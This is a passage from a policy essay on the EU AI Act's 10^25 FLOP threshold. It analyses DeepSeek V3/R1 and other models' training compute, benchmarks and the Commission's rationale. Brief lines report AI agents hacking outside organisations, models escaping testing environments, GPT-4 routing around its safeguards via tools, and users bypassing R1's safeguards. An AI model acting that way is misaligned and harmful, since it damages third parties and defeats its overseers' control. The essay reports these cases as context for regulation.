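| Correlation with development cost | High | Medium to high | Medium | High |

Although compute is not the measure that correlates best with risk, Heim and Koessler prefer it because it is easy to measure and available before training, when capability tests and user counts are not. Spending is also available early, but it mostly reflects the same thing as compute and adds disputes about discounts, salaries and the reuse of chips. SB 1047 avoided some of these disputes by requiring costs to be calculated at market prices, which made its cost test little more than a compute threshold that changed with those prices.

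Whether to prefer compute depends on how much weight early warning deserves. Someone who worries mainly about the theft or misuse of a very capable model will give early warning a lot of weight. Bommasani and the other Stanford researchers had reason to give it less, because they wanted to regulate models according to their impact on society.

Two of the ratings seem too favourable. Compute is rated "high" for outside checks, but that rating depends on a system of reporting by cloud companies that the EU has not set up. User numbers are rated "high" for measurement, but users are hard to count when anyone can download a model, a difficulty the Stanford researchers had acknowledged.

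Based on the table, a regulator could start with compute, test the models above the threshold, and add user numbers after release to find popular models below it. Heim and Koessler recommend such combinations. Annex XIII includes both capability tests and user numbers, but as grounds for designation, so nobody has to collect them for every model below 10^25 FLOP.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

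Hooker and Google had both pointed out that developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. Heim's answer goes back to an earlier paper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate the effect of better chips from that of better algorithms:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

Here i is the money a developer invests, and b is the number of operations that money buys, a number that depends on hardware prices, f_h. The model's performance, p, depends on b and on the efficiency of the algorithms, f_a. Only a change in f_a alters what a developer can achieve with 10^25 operations.

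A more efficient algorithm lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because doing so takes less compute (the "access effect"). It also lets every developer get a better model from the compute it already has (the "performance effect"). Critics of thresholds tend to emphasise the access effect, but the performance effect benefits the largest developers too.

Suppose a dangerous ability initially takes 10^25 FLOP to produce. Three developers have fixed budgets of 10^25, 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP, and better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, a rate the Institute's article cites for language models. The largest developer can produce the ability immediately, the middle one after about 30 months, and the smallest after about five years. But after 30 months, the largest developer can use its 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would originally have taken 10^26. It is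 still ahead and likely to be the first to encounter the next dangerous ability.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising the largest developers can deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time". Governments can use the interval before smaller developers catch up to prepare defences. If a new model can find flaws in software, for instance, companies can use it to repair their programs before attackers have a comparable model. Preparing defences works less well in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence. The interval disappears if the leading developer publishes its model or somebody steals it. Where performance reaches a ceiling, as it has in recognising handwritten digits, the leader stops pulling ahead and the others catch up.

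Whether algorithmic progress is a reason to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on what the regulator wants to cover. To keep covering models with a fixed capability, it has to lower the number. To follow the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any time, it has to raise it. Starting from 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023, the two aims lead to very different thresholds three years later. The first calculation uses the same nine-month halving, and the second uses Heim and Koessler's estimate that the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year:

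Fixed capability: 10^25 ÷ 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Frontier: 10^25 × 4^3 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

The results differ by a factor of about a thousand. A threshold fixed at 10^25 serves neither aim well, because it misses newer models as capable as those it first covered and includes a growing number far behind the leading models.

Lowering the threshold would give regulators many more models to supervise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The Institute's article counts more than 200 above 10^23 FLOP. Heim and Koessler also treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a regulator might need to lower the threshold, not the rate it should adopt. If society gets better at dealing with a given capability, models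 with that capability pose less risk. And if years of testing show that models of a certain size are harmless, the regulator should raise the threshold, because it set the original one partly out of caution.

California's legislators moved from one aim to the other while amending SB 1047. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered models likely to perform as well as those trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, whatever compute they had used. That clause would have kept the law tied to a fixed level of capability. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the clause and added the cost condition, which would have narrowed the law over time.

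Another way to hold the capability constant is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms have become four times as efficient since 2023, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms. Heim and Koessler found the idea promising but advised regulators against using it for now. The adjustment depends on the test used to measure the improvement, and nobody can calculate it reliably before the model exists.

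The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so Heim and Koessler infer that the threshold should follow the frontier, which in practice means raising it. This is the most natural reading of the definition. But a rising threshold, like Hooker's relative one, can stop covering models that are still dangerous when many more developers can train them. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will have to rely on designation or other laws for such models.

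Heim and Koessler recommended reviewing a threshold at least every couple of months. The Institute's article cites research in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval. Article 51(3) sets no interval and requires the Commission to change the threshold only "when necessary".

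## DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a test of the objections

Hooker's examples of small models beating large ones all involved models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so they did not show that the European threshold misclassifies anything. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provided a better example within months of her essay, when it released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, in January 2025. The company's technical papers on the two models give enough detail to work out their training compute and compare it with their test results.

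### A third of the threshold

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations is about a third of the threshold, and it is consistent with the reported chip-hours. The main run took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Performing that many operations in that time would require each chip to average about 340 trillion per second, or 35% of the H100's peak, which is a plausible rate for a large run. Later stages of training bring the total to about 3.4 × 10^24. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which made training cheaper but doesn't lower the official count.

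Synthetic data makes the total less certain. DeepSeek used an early internal version of R1 to write fine-tuning examples for V3 in mathematics, programming and logic, and under the Commission's later rules the computation used to generate such private data counts towards the total. But generating the data would have had to take nearly twice as much computation as the rest of V3's training to bring the model over 10^25, which is very unlikely for a fine-tuning set of 1.5 million examples.

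V3 may also have benefited from publicly accessible synthetic data, which the Commission does not count toward the compute threshold. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such data in the final phase of pre-training.

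DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $16 million, a little more than Heim and Koessler's assumptions imply at ordinary utilisation.

### V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Meta used about 11.5 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for V3. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though both are probably above the threshold. DeepSeek ran the four models on the same tests, with these results in percent:

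| Test | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
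| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

V3 beat Llama on all six tests. Claude scored higher than V3 on science questions and software repair, and GPT-4o scored higher on factual questions. The olympiad result is especially good evidence because the competition took place after V3's training data ended. DeepSeek removed text that overlapped with test questions but concedes that paraphrases of older questions may remain.

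Comparing the two base models, before any fine-tuning, helps test Heim and Koessler's argument that more compute lowers loss and lower loss brings capability. Llama, which was trained with more compute, had a slightly lower loss on a standard collection of text, at 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548 for V3. But V3 scored higher on a mathematics test, with 61.6% against 49.0%, and on the programming problems of HumanEval, with 65.2% against 54.9%.

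Google had argued in 2023 that better architectures, training methods and data would weaken the link between compute and capability, and V3 benefited from all three. One of its new methods trained the model to predict an additional token as well as the next one. In a trial on a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7%, while the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 67.5% to 66.6%.

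### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known result, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and gave a reward for correct work. The training procedure then scored each answer relative to the others:

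A = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The procedure makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones, without anyone showing it how to reason. (DeepSeek also gave a small set of rewards for the correct format.)

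R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, and they became longer over time. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This method needs a base model that is fairly good. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the procedure has nothing to strengthen. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, that falls to 1.6%. The main training run therefore still matters, even though the reinforcement learning uses much less compute. DeepSeek itself credits the large amount of mathematics and code in V3's training data.

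R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples before a first round of reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned on about 800,000 further examples, most of them correct answers that the model had written, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

All this took 147,000 H800 chip-hours, including 101,000 for R1-Zero, and cost 294,000 dollars at the same rental price. That is about 5% of the chip-hours for V3. If the chips ran at the same average speed, the added compute was

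147,000 × 3,600 × (3.4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

which brings the total for R1 to about 3.6 × 10^24. The real figure is probably lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text.

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the result with V3 and with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, using OpenAI's published scores:

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
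| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The gains were largest where a program can easily check the answer. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take a long time to run, and R1 improved less there. R1 also remained far behind o1 in factual knowledge. Still, it doubled V3's score in the mathematics competition through further training that used a twentieth as many chip-hours as V3's, which is the kind of improvement Davidson and colleagues had described a year earlier.

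DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on the same 800,000 examples. The largest was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Three passes through the examples, about 13 billion tokens in all, would take

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.3 × 10^10) ≈ 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

less than a thousandth of the compute for training a Llama model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports that the new models reasoned better than the originals. Under the Commission's indicative one-third rule, a change this small would not normally make DeepSeek the provider of a new model.

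New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, deals with distillation more directly. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* explains that the act covers models distilled from a model that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of compute to train. R1 is far below both figures, so the New York law would not cover the models DeepSeek distilled from it either.

### Whether V3 and R1 had high-impact capabilities

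The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the result depends on which models existed at the time. V3 matched the best models that answer without long reasoning, but OpenAI already had o1, which scored about twice as high on AIME. The case that V3 had high-impact capabilities is therefore weaker than the case for R1, which equalled o1 in competition mathematics and nearly equalled it in competitive programming. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in a style-adjusted ranking by Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers.

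R1 could not use search engines or calculators, and it was much worse than o1 at factual questions. Regulators could reasonably have disagreed about whether it matched the leading models overall, but it came close enough to confirm the critics' central prediction that a model trained with well under 10^25 FLOP could rival the best.

Pilz and colleagues' defence of supervising the largest developers partly holds up. OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, so a regulator watching OpenAI would have had some warning of what such models could do. Larger developers could also use DeepSeek's method on models with more compute, which would help them stay ahead. But four months is a short time to prepare defences, and DeepSeek then published both its method and the model.

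DeepSeek's models give little support to the objection that companies will train up to the edge of the threshold. A company doing that would have stopped near 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and V3 used a little over a third of that. The European duties had not begun to apply when the models were trained, and DeepSeek describes its choices as ways to save money.

R1's developers acknowledge that users can bypass its safeguards to obtain plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They rate the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to GPT-4o's, and warn that others can fine-tune the public version to weaken its protections. But Mistral 7B, a far less capable model, had already given bomb-making instructions in 2023. To establish systemic risk in the Act's sense, an evaluator would need evidence beyond mathematics and programming scores that R1 made some large-scale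 harm significantly more likely than weaker models did.

### Designation in practice

In the spring of 2025, the Commission accepted that DeepSeek posed a problem for the threshold. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that many models were probably above the threshold already (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*). He expected the Commission to adjust the number over time and add benchmarks, and noted that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities.

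Regnier's two observations imply opposite changes to the threshold. To include models like R1, the Commission would have to lower it to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also bring in many more models. Raising it would reduce the number of models covered but leave R1 even further below the threshold. Pinsent Masons thought an increase would suit the Commission's wider effort to cut regulation. The Commission can avoid this conflict by designating models individually.

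The law firm thought the Commission would very likely consider "a mainstream app like DeepSeek" for designation, whatever its training compute. The Act designates models, not apps, but popularity counts under Annex XIII. Among the other criteria, R1's size, training data and benchmark results favour designation, while its compute and inability to use tools count against it. Its reach is hard to establish, as with any model that people can download.

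Designation would add considerably to DeepSeek's duties. A developer that publishes a model under an open licence is exempt from some of the ordinary documentation duties. If the model has systemic risk, the developer loses this exemption and also takes on the four extra duties.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies. It prohibits certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and requires notification of others from 10^23 FLOP. By compute alone, V3 falls in the notification range. A similar lower tier in the EU could give the Commission information about such models without imposing the full duties on their developers.

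The Commission had promised to clarify how it would classify models, drawing on work by its Joint Research Centre. According to JRC (2025), a pool of experts worked on the subject from September 2024 to June 2025 and informed the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines left the threshold at 10^25. The Commission can also specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*), so it could make the grounds for designating a model like R1 more specific.

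It remains unclear whether the Commission has designated R1 or any other model below the threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. This first enforcement test raises a different legal question, whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

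### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Among the largest developers, too, a better model can take less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including programming and search. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Had GPT-5 continued that trend, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

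Epoch AI attributes the reversal to the kind of training that produced R1. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. In a simplified example, a company that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks competition left it too little time for the necessary experiments and data collection.

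If both models are above 10^25 FLOP, as seems likely, the reversal does not change their classification under the Act. It would matter more under a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run. If the older model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and its better successor 2.5 × 10^25, the existing threshold would cover both, but the relative one would be 3 × 10^25 and would miss the better model.

Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would reach 100% in eight months, and further gains would then require much more total compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there is no reliable public estimate of its training compute to check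 the prediction against.

### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

V3 was not an isolated case. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the developer's technical report, the model uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

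The next generation is closer to the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104.2 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 49 billion, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The number of training tokens at which each would reach 10^25 FLOP is:

Kimi K3: 10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.042 × 10^11) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

V4 Pro: 10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

K3 is probably above the threshold. Even if Moonshot used only as many tokens for K3 as for K2, pre-training would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a modest amount of reinforcement learning would have been enough to pass the threshold. V4 Pro could be on either side, because it would need more than twice as many tokens as V3 to reach the threshold.

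According to Moonshot's Kimi website, K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's. A model trained with K3's methods and 10^25 FLOP should then perform roughly as well as one trained with K2's methods and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. So even if both companies have now passed the threshold, a developer that adopts their methods could match much of their models' ability with less than 10^25 FLOP.

No reliable public estimate exists of the training compute used for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, or for the leading closed models of that year. In January 2025, R1 was a leading model with training compute below 10^25 FLOP. At the end of 2026, no leading model is known to be below that level, but the published figures are too incomplete to rule out that one is.

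## The EU's published reasons for the number

DeepSeek's models were evidence that the threshold was too high, while the growing number of models above 10^25 FLOP was evidence that it was too low. To decide whether to raise or lower it, the Commission would need to know what the threshold is for. Hooker complained in 2024 that no government with a compute threshold had explained why it chose its number over a larger or smaller one. She included the US and the EU, whose thresholds differed by a factor of ten although the two governments settled on them within weeks of each other in late 2023.

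The EU institutions have explained fairly well why the law counts compute at all. They have said less about why the threshold is 10^25, and least about why a model above it should count as posing systemic risk.

The Commission normally explains such choices in an impact assessment, a study that accompanies a proposed law. As Kutterer notes, it published one with its proposal for the AI Act in 2021. That assessment could not justify 10^25, because the proposal contained no compute threshold and no special class of large models. The published reasons are therefore mostly in the Act's recitals and in the questions and answers that the Commission has posted since the political deal.

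### Why the law counts compute

Recital 111 describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. Recital 112 adds the practical reason that developers know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, and the European Commission repeats this in its questions and answers. Both reasons are among the advantages that Heim and Koessler later claimed for compute.

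Recital 111 also says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Compute predicts general capability reasonably well among models from the same period, but much less well when a model from 2023 is compared with one from 2026. How well it predicts systemic risk is harder to judge, because few people have measured that risk. The recital accounts for some of these limits, since it also says that benchmarks should supplement the threshold and that the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society.

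All of these are reasons to use compute at some level, and they would support 10^24 or 10^26 equally well.

### Why 10^25

In December 2023, shortly after the deal, the Commission published questions and answers about the Act. It said that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It added that the capabilities of such models were not yet well enough understood, and that it could raise or lower the threshold later. Hooker's complaint was therefore a little unfair to the EU, which had given a reason, though a brief one without data, seven months before her essay.

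In an explanation online in December 2024, the European Commission wrote that the Act "initially" sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models. By March 2025, it had dropped "initially" and added that the most advanced models are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models so far. Dropping the word made no legal difference, because under Recital 111 the number is still an initial threshold that should change with the technology. The addition repeats the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities and doesn't explain why those capabilities begin around 10^25 FLOP.

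The Commission's reason is brief, but The Future Society's counts from late 2023 lend it some support. By those counts, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no models, 10^25 covered two, and 10^24 would have added eight more, including GPT-3.5. That made 10^25 the obvious choice for legislators who wanted a round number that covered only the very best models.

Any threshold between the compute of the second-largest and third-largest models would have covered the same two models. This is a minor fault, since most legal limits are round numbers, and a speed limit of 50 km/h doesn't need a study showing that 49 is safe and 51 dangerous. The more serious problem is that the Commission's reason depends on the date. It explains why 10^25 was a sensible threshold in December 2023, but the same reasoning supports changing the threshold once ordinary models exceed it.

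The Commission also mentions the cost of a training run this large, but does not give it as the reason for the number. Cost could have been a reasonable basis, because it would have directed the duties at developers who can afford them. But the threshold would then have had to rise as chips got cheaper.

### Why a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk

The European Commission argues that the most advanced models may bring new kinds of systemic risk because they go beyond what earlier models could do. Together with its 2023 remark about poorly understood capabilities, this amounts to a precautionary argument that developers should test the newest models carefully because nobody has fully explored what they can do.

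That is a good reason to require tests of the newest models, but it supports a threshold of 10^25 FLOP only while those models are just above the threshold. By the end of 2026, researchers and users had been studying GPT-4 and its contemporaries for more than three years. A new model of similar ability does not advance the state of the art, even if its developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it.

Kutterer criticised the link between capability and systemic risk in January 2024, a month after the deal. She accepted the common view that risk increases with capability but found it much less clear how to measure either. She also called the definitions tautological. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, and defines those in terms of the most advanced models. A regulator can use these definitions to reach the 10^25 presumption without naming a danger or showing that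 it becomes serious near the threshold.

Kutterer looked for the dangers in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4, which she assumed the threshold would cover. The document lists about a dozen risks, including invented facts, bias, disinformation, help with weapons, and threats to privacy and cybersecurity. Most had already appeared in smaller, earlier models. The new risk that people had observed arose when GPT-4 interacted with other systems. When testers chained it with other tools, it could find risky alternatives to things its safeguards blocked. Other risks, such as a model copying itself, were still hypothetical.

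If a systemic risk must be entirely new in the most advanced models, GPT-4 provided very little evidence for putting the threshold at 10^25. But a list of kinds of risk doesn't show how severe each one is. A small model may give a would-be attacker useless advice about a pathogen while a large one gives useful advice, and both would be listed under weapons. Hacker and colleagues later found that the law best supports a reading in which a risk can qualify if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. Applying that reading to 10^25 would require comparing models above and below the threshold, and the Commission's questions and answers include no such comparison.

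Kutterer also compared 10^25 with 10^26, which *Frontier AI Regulation* had given in July 2023 as an example of a level at which a model might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. She could not tell whether these were the same as the Act's "high-impact" capabilities, or how the EU's lower number related to the higher one. The two numbers don't necessarily conflict, because 10^26 concerned future models (no publicly known model had reached it at the time), while the Commission said it wanted to capture existing ones.

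Kutterer found no common method for deciding when a risk becomes systemic, and looked for guidance in a study of Russian disinformation that the Commission had published in connection with the Digital Services Act (DSA). The study combined the severity of harmful content with the size of its audience, so more harmful content could become a systemic risk with fewer readers. She thought the Commission might approach models in a similar way, though the method doesn't transfer directly, because a model's answers are not public in the way that platform posts are.

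Suppose one model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent, and another slightly favours male applicants when it ranks CVs. Under the study's approach, the first could pose a systemic risk with a hundred users, while the second might need millions. Training compute gives some indication of how severe a model's harm could be, but not of how many people will use the model. A compute-only threshold is therefore easier to justify for weapons than for bias.

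The Commission's examples of systemic risk have moved in the same direction. In December 2024 it listed weapons development, loss of control over autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale. By March 2025 only weapons and loss of control remained. The shorter list fits a compute threshold better, but the recital it is based on still includes discrimination and disinformation.

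Kutterer suggested that the legislators may have let companies contest the classification because they knew so little about the systemic risks of very capable models. She expected the unclear definitions to encourage such challenges. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, has a similar procedure, under which the Commission had already opened four investigations into challenges by Microsoft and Apple. A right to contest the presumption is a sensible way to correct individual mistakes, but it puts the burden of proof on the company, while the EU has published little evidence for the presumption.

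### The Joint Research Centre, the code and the guidelines

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, brought together experts to study how to classify models. They started work nine months after the deal, so their findings could not have been a reason for choosing the number, though they could help the Commission decide whether to keep it.

The study that Heim and three co-authors wrote for the Centre comes closest to a method for setting a threshold. Their target of the 10 to 20 most advanced models would make the threshold much easier to judge. If 60 models were above it, people could agree that it was too low, even if they disagreed about how dangerous the models were. The Commission aims to capture "the most advanced models" but gives no number, so it is hard to tell when the threshold no longer does this.

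The European Commission excluded from the code of practice any update to the thresholds or criteria for classifying models. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs drafted the code, and nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals took part. The participants could discuss what developers of systemic-risk models should do, but the process did not give them another opportunity to discuss publicly which models should be in that class.

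The Commission then published guidelines on 18 July 2025. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) presented them as a response to companies that had criticised the Act's burden, and as a way to give businesses more clarity. The guidelines explained how to count compute and how to contest a classification. They could not change the 10^25 threshold, because it is set in the Act and the Commission needs a delegated act to alter it.

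### Counts of models above the threshold

The number of models above the threshold grew quickly during this time. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026, tens of models looked set to pass the threshold in the coming months.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 2 | The Future Society's count |
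| August 2024 | 8 | Stanford researchers' list, based on Epoch AI's estimates |
| April 2026 | Tens expected to cross within months | Bertuzzi |
| End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | Forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |

These figures are not strictly comparable. They rest largely on outsiders' estimates, and the lists may include models that nobody sells in the EU, possibly ByteDance's MegaScale. The Commission should have better figures, because developers must notify it of models that cross the threshold.

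The trend is still clear enough to test the Commission's reason for the number. In December 2023, "above 10^25 FLOP" and "among the most advanced models" described almost the same few models. If a hundred or more models exceed the threshold, it can't be used to identify the most advanced ones in any ordinary sense.

### From "too high" to "too low"

In December 2023 Hacker thought the threshold was too high and wanted it lowered to 10^24. By 2025 companies were asking the Commission to raise it. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had also urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi called the threshold outdated because it reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier.

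The main reason for the change is that the number stayed the same while training runs grew. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, by Davidson and colleagues' estimate, so the threshold was half the compute of a leading model. If the largest runs had then grown fourfold each year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, three years of growth would give

2 × 10^25 × 4^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP,

and 10^25 would be less than 1% of that. The true figure for 2026 is uncertain, and growth has not been steady, as GPT-5 showed. But even if the largest run were only 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have fallen from half of the leader's compute to a twentieth.

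The critics also had different aims. Hacker wanted to cover widely used models such as GPT-3.5, while companies wanted fewer duties.

Both complaints can be correct. Raising the threshold to exclude mediocre models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would leave a model like R1 even further below it, so no single compute threshold can correct both errors.

The Commission's explanation favours the complaint that the threshold is too low. The Commission wants the threshold to "single out the most advanced models" as the state of the art evolves, and accepts that the class of models it covers may change as society adapts to more capable ones. If banks and hospitals have learned to defend against the cyberattacks that a 2023 model can assist, a new model with the same ability adds less risk.

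A low threshold also burdens developers and the AI Office. If The Future Society's estimate of about one million euros per model still held, developers would pay roughly 100 to 300 million euros for the 103 to 306 models in the 2028 forecast, compared with 2 million for the two models of 2023. The real total would probably be lower, because a company with several models can reuse staff and documents. The AI Office would have to divide its attention among many more models, including some that it has little reason to worry about.

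### Raising the threshold and designating exceptions

According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year. The source was an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. A review doesn't commit the Commission to a new number, which is consistent with Bertuzzi's account two months later.

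The same note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which is awkward because a higher threshold would make the law depend more on designating models under those criteria. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. This would probably be harmless for most models of that generation. But a new model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and better methods might be very capable, and the Commission would have to find and designate it under criteria that remain vague.

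The European Commission gives a little guidance on designation in its answers on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This guidance would help with a model like the one in the example if that model worked well as an agent. It helps less with a model like R1, which reasoned well but could not use tools.

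Bertuzzi saw the threshold as an early test of how the EU would reconcile adaptability with legal predictability. These aims conflict less when the Commission raises the threshold than when it lowers it, though raising it may leave the public less protected. A company that prepared for the duties has wasted some money if a higher threshold then excludes its model. If the Commission lowered the threshold, the duties could apply to a model that a company had already released, perhaps for anyone to download.

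### Article 51(2) at the end of 2026

Parliament and the member states could have changed the number when they amended the Act in July 2026, but they left it at 10^25. European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amends Article 50 and then Article 56, but not Article 51, which contains the threshold. In the recitals, the legislators explain that parts of the Act needed changing because technical standards for high-risk systems and national arrangements for supervising them were late. They did not need to explain the threshold, since they were not changing it. The Commission's page for Article 51 still gave 10^25 on 27 July 2026, so it was almost certainly the legal threshold when enforcement began six days later.

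The amending regulation also preserved the Commission's power to change the threshold by delegated act. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the five years end, or by about 1 November 2028. By then, if the forecast is right, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will be in the hundreds or close to it.

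After the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council of a delegated act changing the threshold, they have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three months. The act can take effect sooner only if both tell the Commission that they will not object. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted such an act since July 2026. For a new threshold to be in force on 5 December, the Commission would normally have had to notify Parliament and the Council by about 5 September.

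The European Parliament and Council also gave the AI Office more to supervise. It now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. Parliament and Council promised it adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure. The extra work gives the office a stronger reason to want a systemic-risk class limited to the models most worth examining.

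### How enforcement uses the threshold

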